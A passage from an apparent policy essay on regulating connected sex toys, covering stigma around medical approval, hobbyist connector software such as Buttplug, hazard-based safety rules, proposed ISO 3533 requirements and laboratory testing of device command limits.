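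One objection to medical regulation is stigma. Some people would find it insulting to need a medical regulator's permission for a product meant for pleasure, as though wanting one were a symptom of illness. Another objection is that medical regulators weigh risks against health benefits, so if pleasure doesn't count as a benefit, even a tiny risk could be too much. The EU avoids this problem for its non-medical products by assessing whether they perform as claimed with an acceptably low risk. But stigma is also part of the case for regulation, since embarrassed customers are less likely to get companies to fix problems.

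Hobby software is the hardest case. A hobbyist who publishes a free connector can't run a quality system, and banning the code wouldn't remove it from the internet. If device makers were responsible for every command, they might block outside software completely. This would stop some dangerous commands, but it would also end projects like Buttplug, which let people set their own limits and keep using a toy after its maker's app disappears.

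Basing the rules on the hazard instead of the claim would avoid most of these problems. An ordinary vibrator that the wearer can remove in a second doesn't need the same review as a device that they can't take off or that can injure them before they react. Muscle stimulators, thrusting machines and locks should have an outside test. The final draft of ISO's standard already requires a qualified third party to assess products that stimulate the genitals with electricity.

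For everything else, the current review of ISO 3533 could add a few inexpensive requirements: an off switch that overrides later commands, a time limit for battery-powered toys as well as mains-powered ones, a button press before a new phone can connect, and a defined response when the connection drops. Governments could then make those requirements compulsory, since a voluntary standard has little effect on the companies most likely to ignore it. A confidential way for wearers and emergency staff to report injuries would help more than requiring only the maker to report them.

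Regulators can also relax some rules to learn more. In a pilot that began taking applications in January 2026, makers of certain digital health devices can ask the FDA not to enforce some requirements while it gathers evidence from real use. The pilot is tied to a particular Medicare programme, so a sexual device is unlikely to qualify, but a similar arrangement could suit therapeutic devices run by a language model.

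The most useful single test for hobby software would be done by a laboratory on the device itself, without involving the hobbyist. The laboratory could send the device every command its radio accepts, in any order and for any length of time, and check that the heat, force, current and running time stay within safe limits. A device that passed could accept commands from any connector with much less risk of injury.
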